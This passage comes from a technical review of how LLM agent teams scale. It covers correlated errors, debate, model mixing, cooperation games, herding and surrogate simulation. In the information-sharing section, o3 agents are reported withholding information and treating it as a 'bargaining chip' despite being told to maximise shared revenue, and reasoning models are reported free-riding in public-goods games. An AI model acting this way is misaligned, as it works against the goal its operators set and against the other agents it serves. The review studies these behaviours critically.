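N uncorrelated agents count as N independent agents, but if the correlation ρ is fixed and positive, the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ. In the example above, 30 copies count as 2.0 independent agents, and adding more copies can never raise that above 2.1.

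The correlation may itself change with team size. In an earlier paper, published in June, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, model it as

ρ = cN^(−β),

where c sets the overall level of correlation and β sets how fast it falls as the team grows. This β has nothing to do with the majority force, which has the same symbol. The name in the title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose 1913 data showed that people pulling a rope together each contribute less as the group grows.

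If β is 0, the correlation stays constant and the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but only in proportion to N^β. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to N, so doubling a large team roughly doubles the independent information.

### What happens when agents debate

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of 1 to 30 agents. Each agent answered alone in the first round and could revise its answer in the next two. Depending on the condition, agents in those later rounds saw their teammates' answers (debate), only their own previous answer (self-correction), or text of similar length taken from answers to other questions.

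The questions were 724 difficult multiple-choice items (MMLU-Hard), 1,017 maths problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The full set of tests covered three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. Narrower tests covered a larger Qwen model, a Qwen reasoning model and Gemini Flash-Lite.

Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly measured the diversity of the agents' answers. Their count is 1 if all agents give the same answer, 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and N if every answer is different. For 30 agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, the effective sizes were:

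| Questions | Debate | Self-correction | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |

The numbers on multiple-choice questions are low partly because a question with four options cannot produce a count above 4. But the results are far below 4, so this limit doesn't fully explain them. After debating, all 30 agents agreed on 76% of the GPQA questions and were wrong on nearly two thirds of those.

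On the maths problems, debate removed most of the diversity, though much of what it removed was variation among wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured whether agents were right or wrong together, the fitted ceilings were 1.1 for debate and 1.4 for the other two conditions. Agents can therefore give six different answers without providing six independent judgements about which answer is correct.

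Debate did not improve accuracy more than self-correction. In the first round, agents working alone solved 10% of the GSM-Hard problems. Teams of 30 solved 26.4% after debating and 28.2% after self-correction. The prompts asked for an answer before any reasoning, so much of the gain probably came from a second chance to think. In their September study, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that revising answers raised accuracy on school maths by 26.5 points with one teammate and 26.6 points with 29 teammates.

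### Predicting 30 agents from five

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested how well their formula predicts the effective size of larger teams. They fitted c and β to teams of 2, 3 and 5 agents, then predicted the effective size of teams of 7 to 30. They compared the formula with a version that keeps the correlation constant and with two general-purpose curves. The table gives the average relative error of each.

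| Curve | Fitted parameters | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation varies with N | 2 | 5.5% | 11.9% | 5.8% |
| Constant correlation | 1 | 8.3% | 14.1% | 6.6% |
| Power law | 3 | 32.2% | 40.8% | 31.6% |
| Logistic curve | 3 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Tests with five or fewer agents predicted results for teams of 30 with an average error of at most 12%, which is impressive for such a small test. The margin over the last two curves is less impressive, because those curves have three adjustable parameters and were fitted to only three team sizes, so the fit could not show whether their shape was wrong. The constant-correlation formula is a fairer comparison, and it did nearly as well with one parameter. The predictions therefore succeeded mostly because the effective size soon stops growing.

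The paper's worked example is also inconsistent. It lists N_eff/N as 0.93, 0.85 and 0.65 for teams of 2, 3 and 5, but its fitted parameters, c = 0.57 and β = 0.014, imply 0.64, 0.47 and 0.31. The example's prediction for 30 agents does match the published results, so the listed inputs may be wrong, but anyone copying the procedure should check it against the raw data.

Two of the fits for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard lead to very different forecasts. One is from debate, with β rounded to 0, and the other is from agents that answered once without revising.

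| Agents (N) | Debate: c = 0.57, β = 0 | Single answers: c = 0.43, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 (untested extrapolation) | 1.8 | 13 |

For 30 agents in the second column, the correlation is 0.43 × 30^(−0.25) = 0.184, so the effective size is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.184) = 4.7. For 1,000 agents, the correlation falls to 0.076 and the effective size rises to 13.

The figure of 13 is probably too high, even as a measure of diversity. These agents never interact, so adding one cannot change how similar the others are. The count grows because a larger sample includes more of the model's rare answers, and it should level off once the sample covers most of the answers the model is likely to produce.

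The 1.8 could also be too high because agents that read every other agent's answer face more social pressure in a larger team. When Qwen agents debated maths problems, 25% of those that didn't start with the most common answer switched to it in teams of 5, 34% in teams of 10 and 41% in teams of 30. If this trend continued, a team of 1,000 would be closer to a single opinion.

Bertalanič and Fortuna don't claim that their formula holds beyond 30 agents, and they recommend a new pilot for larger teams. They tested it over a sixfold increase in team size, from 5 to 30 agents, and going from 30 to 1,000 would be a further 33-fold increase. They used mostly small open models answering questions with a known correct answer. They did not test whether the behaviour of a few agents can predict how a large group would negotiate, share resources or carry out a long project.

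In a small trial with programming tasks, ten self-correcting agents counted as 1.2 independent agents when compared by which tests their programs passed, and as 3.7 when compared by the code itself. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. A software company might care about either number, since programs that pass the same tests can still have different security flaws.

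### Do different models help?

Bertalanič and Fortuna present mixing models as the only change they tested that raises the ceiling, but the gain was small. Debating teams of 30 with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents had effective sizes of 1.34 on MMLU-Hard, 2.25 on GSM-Hard and 1.27 on GPQA, compared with 1.12, 1.79 and 1.15 for Qwen alone.

Ministral alone reached 1.39, 2.45 and 1.56, higher than the mixed team on all three tasks, although the question sets were not identical. The comparison with Qwen therefore makes mixing look better than it was. The small-team forecasts were also much less accurate for mixed teams, with an average error of 27.4%.

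Panels of stronger models from more companies have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and the measured correlation implies that adding more similar models would not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best model was right more often than the panel.

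On 51 of 1,000 questions, all nine models were wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, so some of these errors may reflect a different reading of ambiguous sentences. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure of independence.

Correlations can be higher still when models make the same kind of forecast. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in whether their trading calls were correct. Three such models count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03 independent voters.

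Lower correlation also doesn't guarantee fewer shared mistakes. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each misjudge 20% of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, the share they both misjudge is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so even uncorrelated models would share an error on 4% of false claims. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured shared errors using simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second model's accuracy can affect the rate of shared errors more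 than which company made it.

Mixing different models has worked better for numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a team of five different small models estimated quantities more accurately than any of its members alone, perhaps because their biases partly cancelled. On questions with a single right answer, mixed teams did not beat their strongest member.

More capable models may offer less variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. In the June experiments, 30 debating agents on GSM-Hard had a diversity count of 1.24 with the larger Qwen model and 1.79 with the smaller one. But a count near 1 is harmless when agents agree because they are all correct, so the rate of shared errors is a more informative measure for accurate models.

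### One stronger agent or many weaker ones

The money spent on extra agents could instead pay for one agent to reason for longer. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) analyses this choice mathematically for questions with two possible answers. It measures an agent's advantage over guessing as twice its accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 60% gives an advantage of 0.2.

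In their model, a lone agent's advantage grows in proportion to B^g, where B is the budget, as long as the agent is only slightly better than chance. (They call g β, but it is unrelated to the two earlier uses of that letter.) With g = 0.3, a budget 100 times larger multiplies the advantage by about 4.

The alternative is a tree of agents. Groups of b agents vote, each group passes its majority answer up a level, and groups of those answers go through another vote. This arrangement avoids the limit on how many messages one agent can read. Each level multiplies a small advantage by

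α = γ[ρ + (1 − ρ)M],

where γ is the reliability of messages, ρ is the correlation within a group, and M is the gain from a vote among independent agents. For groups of five, M is 1.875. If α is 1 or less, each level loses information and a deep tree ends up guessing. If α is above 1, the advantage grows in proportion to N^s, where s = ln α / ln b, until it saturates.

| Correlation ρ | Message reliability γ | Gain per level α | Exponent s | Advantage with 100 times the budget |
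|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.88 | 0.39 | 6.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.44 | 0.23 | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.09 | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.86 | none | falls towards zero |

The tree gains on a single agent only when s is greater than g and the budget is large enough to cover the messages. When g = 0.3, independent agents with perfect messages meet the first condition, but agents with a correlation of 0.5 do not. Liu and colleagues also prove that s cannot exceed 0.5 in this kind of tree, so adding voters is the wrong use of the budget when g is above 0.5. For numerical estimates, averaging the answers of many agents cannot reduce the squared error below ρ times that of a single agent.

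Liu and colleagues checked these results only in simulations that follow the same assumptions. One of these, that the correlation is the same at every level of the tree, seems too optimistic for copies of a single model. Under this assumption, accuracy approaches 100% as levels are added if messages are perfect and α is above 1. But for the model in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.48, accuracy would stop at 70%. A question that misleads one group misleads the others too, so the higher levels receive the same wrong answer from almost every group and cannot correct it. Passing the test is therefore only a reason to run a pilot, though failing it is a good reason to prefer one stronger agent.

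The theory compares adding agents with giving the same model more computation, but buyers can also choose a better model. At the prices given earlier, 80 agents running on GPT-6 Luna cost as much as one running on GPT-6.2 Astra if each agent uses the same number of tokens. If Luna's errors were as correlated as the answers in the debate example, the 80 would count as about 1.7 independent agents, and voting would add little to what one Luna agent could do. The 80 agents would make more sense for a programming task with reliable tests, where only one of them needs to write a correct program.

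## How more capable models change group behaviour

Replacing a group's model with a stronger one can change at least three traits of its agents. *Competence* is how well an agent carries out a task. *Disposition* is how it tends to treat others, for instance whether it helps when it gains nothing by helping. *Reading the group* is the ability to work out what the others are doing and what they will do next.

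In one guessing game, reasoning well is different from predicting what the group will do. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If all players reason perfectly, they all pick 0. But people's first-round guesses typically average around 37, so the winning number is about 25 and a player who reasons their way to 0 loses.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

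Benchmarks usually test a model alone on questions with known answers, so the scores mostly reflect competence. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) examines both competence and cooperation in economic games. The models played close to the theoretical optimum in competitive games and reasoned several steps ahead in the guessing game, but their cooperation rates differed by a factor of 48. Four frontier Anthropic models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation did.

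Models trained to reason before answering seem better at interpreting other agents' behaviour. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models based their choices more on their partner's strategy and were better at distinguishing games that look alike. They cooperated almost every time in a "harmony game", where cooperating is the best choice whatever the partner does.

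Improving one of a model's abilities can also change its disposition, such as how willing it is to cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting. A longer memory would normally count as an improvement, but without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time at both lengths.

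### Ten agents that lose nothing by helping

Yadav and colleagues designed an experiment in which agents gain nothing by refusing to help each other. Ten agents running on the same model play 20 rounds. They start with different parts of a pool of 100 pieces of information, and each agent always has two open tasks, each requiring four specific pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times without penalty.

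An agent keeps a copy of any piece it sends and earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, so sharing neither helps nor hurts it. But every agent is instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system. The best policy is therefore to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task once it is complete. A task takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks over ten two-round periods. A coded version of this policy finished 204, which is used as the maximum.

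The eight models reached between 6% and 79% of that ceiling, and OpenAI's o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini.

A low score could mean that agents withhold information or that they are bad at asking for it. Yadav and colleagues separated these explanations by automating one side of the exchange at a time. A poor result suggests unwillingness when the system sends all the requests, because an agent then only has to answer them and submit its tasks. It suggests incompetence when the system answers all requests truthfully, because an agent then only has to ask and submit.

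| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shares information readily but is poor at asking for it, while o3 is good at asking but does not share readily. Other evidence also suggests that o3 is unwilling to share. About 39% of the private notes that o3 agents wrote before acting mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though the game has no market. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information shared raised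 o3's output from 34 tasks to 100.

The diagnosis is much less convincing for o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that fail to cooperate, because it reached only 17% when requests were automatic. But automating the requests should have made its job easier, and its score instead fell from 50% to 17%. Only 0.1% of its private notes mentioned withholding, even though the runs they came from averaged just 27 completed tasks.

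Overload seems a better explanation. Every round, the system requests each missing piece from the agents listed as holding it. If the pieces start evenly divided, each agent receives about seven requests in the first round, and the number can rise as copies spread and the directory lists more holders. With automatic requests, messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3, and o3-mini submitted only 61% of the tasks it had the pieces for, down from 95%. Failing to submit a finished task is not a refusal to share, so the test isolates willingness to share only in models that can handle that many messages.

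The same cause may partly explain o3's poor result. In normal play it submitted only 45% of the tasks it had the pieces for, but it submitted all of them when the system handled the replies.

### Twice as many agents

Yadav and colleagues also ran the task with 20 agents, allowing a rare comparison of eight models at two population sizes. They report that agents became far worse at submitting tasks they could finish, with o3-mini's rate falling from 95.4% to 46.8%.

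That comparison looks like a mistake. For all eight models, the 20-agent figure equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum for 20 agents. It measures the group's total output, not the share of finishable tasks that agents submitted. Comparing output with the ceiling at both sizes gives a milder picture:

| Model | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 73% |
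| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 27% |
| o3 | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 7% |

(The 10-agent figures for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini differ slightly from those in the previous table because the paper gives two sets of results for them.)

When the population doubled, DeepSeek-R1 lost about half its relative performance, although its results varied so much between runs that the size of the drop is uncertain. Most other models changed little, and the same models ranked best and worst. For this task, the choice of model mattered far more than doubling the population. But doubling is a small increase, and the number of pieces of information stayed at 100.

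### How little eight models can establish

Yadav and colleagues measured capability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people choosing the better of two anonymous answers. The correlation between a model's rating and its group's output was 0.16 (p = 0.71). They conclude that capability does not predict cooperation.

That conclusion is weak because it rests on only eight models. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.16 runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with capability helping or hurting a lot. Only a measured correlation beyond about 0.71 in either direction would have been statistically significant. The true correlation would need to be about 0.85 for a sample this small to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

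Four of the eight models come from OpenAI, so the eight are not independent examples either. The OpenAI models averaged 28% of the ceiling, compared with 55% for the other four. If a company's training methods shape its models' disposition, as the economic games suggest, a correlation across a handful of companies mixes the effect of capability with the effect of the maker.

The comparison of o3 with o3-mini shows, without relying on a correlation, that a more capable model can do much worse in a group, so a buyer cannot assume an upgrade will help.

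### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models contribute less to a public good. Seven agents played 15 rounds and each received 20 tokens per round. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. If all seven agents were in the same pool, each token contributed returned 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it.

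In each round, agents could choose a pool whose members could spend further tokens to reward or punish one another. Punishing cost one token and took three from the target. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, and 40 if everyone free-rode.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
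| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Each of the five reasoning variants contributed less than any of the four traditional models. The gap also appears among OpenAI's models, so differences between companies cannot fully explain it.

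In the three o3-mini rows, more reasoning did not lead to more free-riding. The model contributed more when it reasoned for longer, but its payoff still fell. Agents at the high setting relied more on punishment and earned 37.0 tokens per round, less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed anything.

Free-riding in this game may also reflect a model's competence more than its disposition. The prompts gave the agents no goal. A model that assumes it should collect tokens, and correctly works out that each contribution returns less than it gives up, will keep its tokens. A weaker model with the same assumption might contribute because it didn't work this out. This explanation doesn't work for o3 in the information-sharing task, where the instructions stated a shared goal and agents earned nothing by withholding information.

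### Herding in thirteen models

More capable models look better in the study of popularity, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Agents took turns choosing four titles from a list of 48 songs, reading their lyrics and deciding which to recommend. In the independent version, agents could not see what others had done. In the weak-influence version, they saw how many recommendations each song already had, and in the strong-influence version, the list was also sorted by popularity. For each of 13 models, the experiment included one independent population of 1,440 agents and 16 influenced populations of 720 each.

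The main measure is how far an influenced population's recommendations departed from the independent ones:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in the influenced population and qᵢ is its share in the independent one. D is zero if the shares are identical. If two songs would have had equal shares but influence made the split 80:20, D is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.19.

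Under strong influence, models with higher scores on a composite intelligence index herded less, with a rank correlation of −0.85. Under weak influence, the correlation was −0.55 and narrowly missed statistical significance. With 13 models, −0.85 is strong evidence of a relationship. Its cause is unclear because the five reasoning models tended to score higher, so the reduced herding could come from reasoning or from general ability. Under strong influence, four of the five herded less than every non-reasoning model, but GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, did not. This hints that reasoning alone is not enough, though it is a single case.

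Lower susceptibility did not make populations good at recovering from a bad start. In the human experiment that this one is based on, later choices moved back towards the songs people liked independently in 15 of 16 populations. Among the language models, the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The human participants listened to real songs and downloaded them, so the two experiments are only roughly comparable.

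These results seem to conflict with the consensus experiment of De Marzo and colleagues, where more capable models followed the majority more strongly and could agree in larger groups. This is probably because agents in the consensus experiment chose between two meaningless labels, so the majority was their only information, while the song agents could judge the lyrics. A capable model may follow the majority when it has no other information and rely on its own judgement when it does. If so, a majority force measured on arbitrary labels is weak evidence of how much the same model will conform on a task where it can judge the options.

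### When a stronger agent gains less from a team

Kim and colleagues studied competence more directly by comparing single agents with small teams on six benchmarks covering finance, web research, planning in a computer game, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. They tested four kinds of team. In *independent* teams, agents work alone and a final step combines their answers. In *centralised* teams, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In *decentralised* teams, agents debate with each other. *Hybrid* teams have an orchestrator and also allow messages between members.

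On average across tasks, teams did about as well as single agents, but the results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, success rose from 35% with a single agent to 63% with centralised teams, because agents could research filings, news and operations at the same time. In the planning game, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and success fell from 57% to 17% with independent teams.

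The 45% threshold, above which teams tend to stop helping, comes from an equation with 20 parameters fitted to 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture. With every quantity rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the terms that produce the threshold are

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × single-agent success.

The effect reaches zero when single-agent success is 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to 45%.

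That threshold is imprecise. The 0.040 estimate has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The average single agent in the data also succeeds 46.6% of the time, so a threshold above the average should be a little higher than 45%.

A more serious problem is that the 260 results come from only six benchmarks. Results on the same benchmark resemble one another, so treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. Allowing for this raises the p-value of the −0.236 term from 0.004 to 0.105. Kim and colleagues nevertheless call diminishing returns their most robust finding, because the separate term for single-agent success remains significant after the correction. But that term shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better, not that teams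 add less on those tasks.

Individual results on the two newest benchmarks fit the general idea better. On software repair, a centralised team raised GPT-5-nano's score from 5% to 35% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 70% to 50%. The 45% rule was right in 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. That figure can be reproduced by comparing each single agent with the best of its four teams. This comparison favours the teams, because each score is based on 20 tasks and the best of four may be partly luck. The finding that strong agents rarely gain is therefore fairly convincing, but some of the apparent gains for weak agents may be noise.

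### Choosing the best team without predicting its score

An earlier version of the study covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks and reported a cross-validated R² of 0.513, so the equation explained about half the variation in results it had not been fitted to. In the revision, which added two benchmarks, R² fell to 0.373. A simpler equation that uses only the model's index score, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The earlier version also reported an R² of 0.89 for predicting results on a benchmark left out of the fit. The revision gives no such figure and describes predicting success rates on a new benchmark as a challenge.

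Despite its modest R², the equation correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. This is possible because choosing an architecture only requires getting the order right. If the equation predicts 60% for a centralised team and 50% for a single agent, and the real figures are 40% and 30%, both predictions are 20 points too high but the centralised team still ranks first. The task was easier because the equation had been fitted to data from the same benchmarks and models in other combinations.

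Three newer models provide a harder test of the equation. All three scored 75 on the index, just above the previous maximum of 71, so the equation made the same predictions for each.

| Model | Single agent: predicted / actual | Hybrid team: predicted / actual | Best actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% / 45% | 56% / 39% | 48%, centralised and decentralised |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 52% / 36% | 56% / 44% | 50%, decentralised |
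| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52% / 34% | 56% / 40% | 48%, centralised |

The equation wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best. The test covers only one benchmark, web research, but it is the study's only direct check on newer models, and the prediction failed after a step of four points on the index. The models had the same index score but quite different single-agent results. Across the full study, the index correlated only 0.45 with how well models performed alone on the six benchmarks, so it is a rough guide even to competence.

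All of these results come from small groups. Most teams had three agents, sometimes with an orchestrator, and the largest teams, in a side experiment, had nine. In that experiment, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

### Too weak to benefit

Stronger agents sometimes gain more from a team than weaker ones. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested small and large versions of two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, in teams of one to eight. Agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far, and the first agent then gave the final answer. Teams of small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did worse as agents were added, while teams of large models, with 70 or 72 billion, improved at first and then declined.

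Longer conversations might have confused the agents, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with filler text that kept the total length constant. Scores still rose and then fell as agents were added. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5 72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Each subject had only 17 questions, asked three times, so the difference between two agents and four is six answers out of 51. With so few questions, the overall pattern is more believable than the exact peak.

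The two studies are compatible if teams most benefit models of medium ability. An agent needs some competence to use what others write, and a very strong agent has little left to gain. GPT-5-nano, the weak model that improved so much on software repair, is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B. But the studies used different tasks and different kinds of team, and no single experiment has covered the whole range of ability. If the pattern is real, extrapolating from small models to medium ones, or from medium models to the strongest, could get the direction of the trend wrong.

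### How quickly tested models age

Newer models quickly overtake the ones in these studies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the *50% time horizon*, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Its researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). In November 2026, METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

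The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. Earlier in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* put the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Most of the original test tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to build longer ones to keep up with the models.

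Yadav and colleagues presented their results in 2026 using models from 2025. Anyone applying those results to a system planned for 2027 has to extrapolate across two years of model development as well as any increase in population size.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better, so an agent with a tenfold longer horizon is not necessarily ten times better. A straight line through benchmark scores therefore need not mean anything beyond the models tested, which may be part of why the equation of Kim and colleagues failed so soon. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that the measured speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Progress in negotiating or predicting other agents may be slower.

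No comparable trend exists for disposition. The reluctance to share seen in o3 could have disappeared, persisted or grown worse in GPT-6.2 Astra, and time horizons can't be used to predict which. Five new runs with ten agents and 20 rounds would take 1,000 turns. If each turn involved reading 10,000 tokens and writing 1,000, repeating the experiment on Astra would cost only about $120.

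## Predicting large populations from simplified copies of agents

Rerunning a ten-agent experiment on a new model is cheap, but a run with thousands of agents is not. Researchers can avoid most of the expense with a *surrogate*, a cheap statistical or coded model that they fit to an agent's choices and use in the agent's place. The strategies written as code in the cooperation games are surrogates of a kind, except that the language model writes them itself. The usual procedure has five steps:

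1. List the situations an agent can face.
2. Query the language model in each one and record how likely it is to make each choice.
3. Store these probabilities in a table, or fit a formula to them.
4. Simulate as many copies as needed, drawing each copy's choices at random from the stored or fitted probabilities.
5. Run a population with live model calls, at a size that is affordable, and compare the results.

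### A table of stored choices

The naming game suits this procedure because its agents can face only a limited number of situations. Each encounter has four possible results, so there is one possible memory before any encounters, 4 after one encounter and 16 after two. Adding these up to the limit of five encounters gives

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365.

Flint and colleagues wrote each memory into a prompt and read off the model's probabilities for the two words. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. The researchers kept only the scores of the two permitted words, w₁ and w₂, and converted them into a probability:

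P(first word) = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T)).

T is the temperature, which they set to 0.5. If the first word scores one point higher than the second, an agent chooses it with probability 0.88.

Reading the scores is much cheaper than sampling answers. With 400-token prompts, querying all 1,365 memories once would cost about $4.40 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, if OpenAI disclosed the scores. Estimating each probability from 1,000 sampled answers would cost about $4,400. Reading the scores works because the prompt asks for the word before the reason. If agents reasoned first, their choice would depend on whatever reasoning they happened to write, so a single score would not give its probability.

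Flint and colleagues checked the method against live answers from Phi agents with three remembered encounters. They compared the stored probabilities with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 memories, and 4 of the 64 differed significantly at the 5% level. About three would differ by chance even if the stored probabilities were exact. They also compared whole populations for three combinations of model and word pair, and the simulated outcomes closely matched the live ones. Each live result came from only 50 runs, or 20 for Llama. With 20 runs, the measured frequency of an outcome that occurs half the time has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so this comparison could miss moderate differences.

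Passing these checks does not guarantee accuracy in large populations, because a small error in every agent's choices can add up. In the biased random walk described earlier, raising the probability of a step towards one word from 0.5 to 0.502 makes that word win 98% of the time among 1,000 agents. A thousand live answers would be too few to detect an error that small, since their standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. The walk is only a rough guide to the naming game, but it suggests that forecasts are most sensitive to small errors when the agents' responses favour neither word.

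### Formulas for longer lists of situations

The table would need about 1.4 million entries if agents remembered ten encounters instead of five. The number of possible opinion lists in the consensus experiment is far larger. De Marzo and colleagues did not have to list them all, because their fitted curve depends only on the size of the majority.

A fitted curve also lets a researcher study an agent in a huge population without running the whole population. The researcher can write a fictitious list of 10,000 opinions and show it to a single agent. With the token counts assumed earlier, 2,000 such queries would cost about $800 on Astra, compared with about $40,000 for a live run with 10,000 agents.

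More complicated agents need more inputs. In the July 2026 preprint *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin built surrogates for EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. One equation predicts work and another predicts spending, each with five inputs and a constant, so twelve fitted numbers describe a household. Collecting 3,000 decisions from DeepSeek cost $0.44. One or two thousand decisions were enough for surrogates with four or more terms per equation. Surrogates with fewer terms stayed inaccurate however many decisions Itkin used.

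### When one average can replace everyone

A simulation can track thousands of simplified agents separately or, more drastically, replace them all with one average agent. Itkin's theory uses what the agents see to predict the error this replacement causes.

Suppose that every agent sees the population average, g. Its next output is a times its current output, plus a response f(g), plus random noise. Averaging over all agents gives

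next average = a × g + f(g) + average noise.

The one-average surrogate predicts the first two terms exactly. Its only error is the average of the agents' noise, which typically has size σ/√N if each agent's noise has standard deviation σ. With σ = 1, the error is about 0.1 for 100 agents and 0.01 for 10,000.

Now suppose that the population consists of equal communities, each with its own news feed, and that each feed is slightly wrong in its own way. Members of a community all receive the same wrong signal, so adding members does not cancel the error. If agents respond to the signal in a straight line, the average error is about

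√(2v / (πB)),

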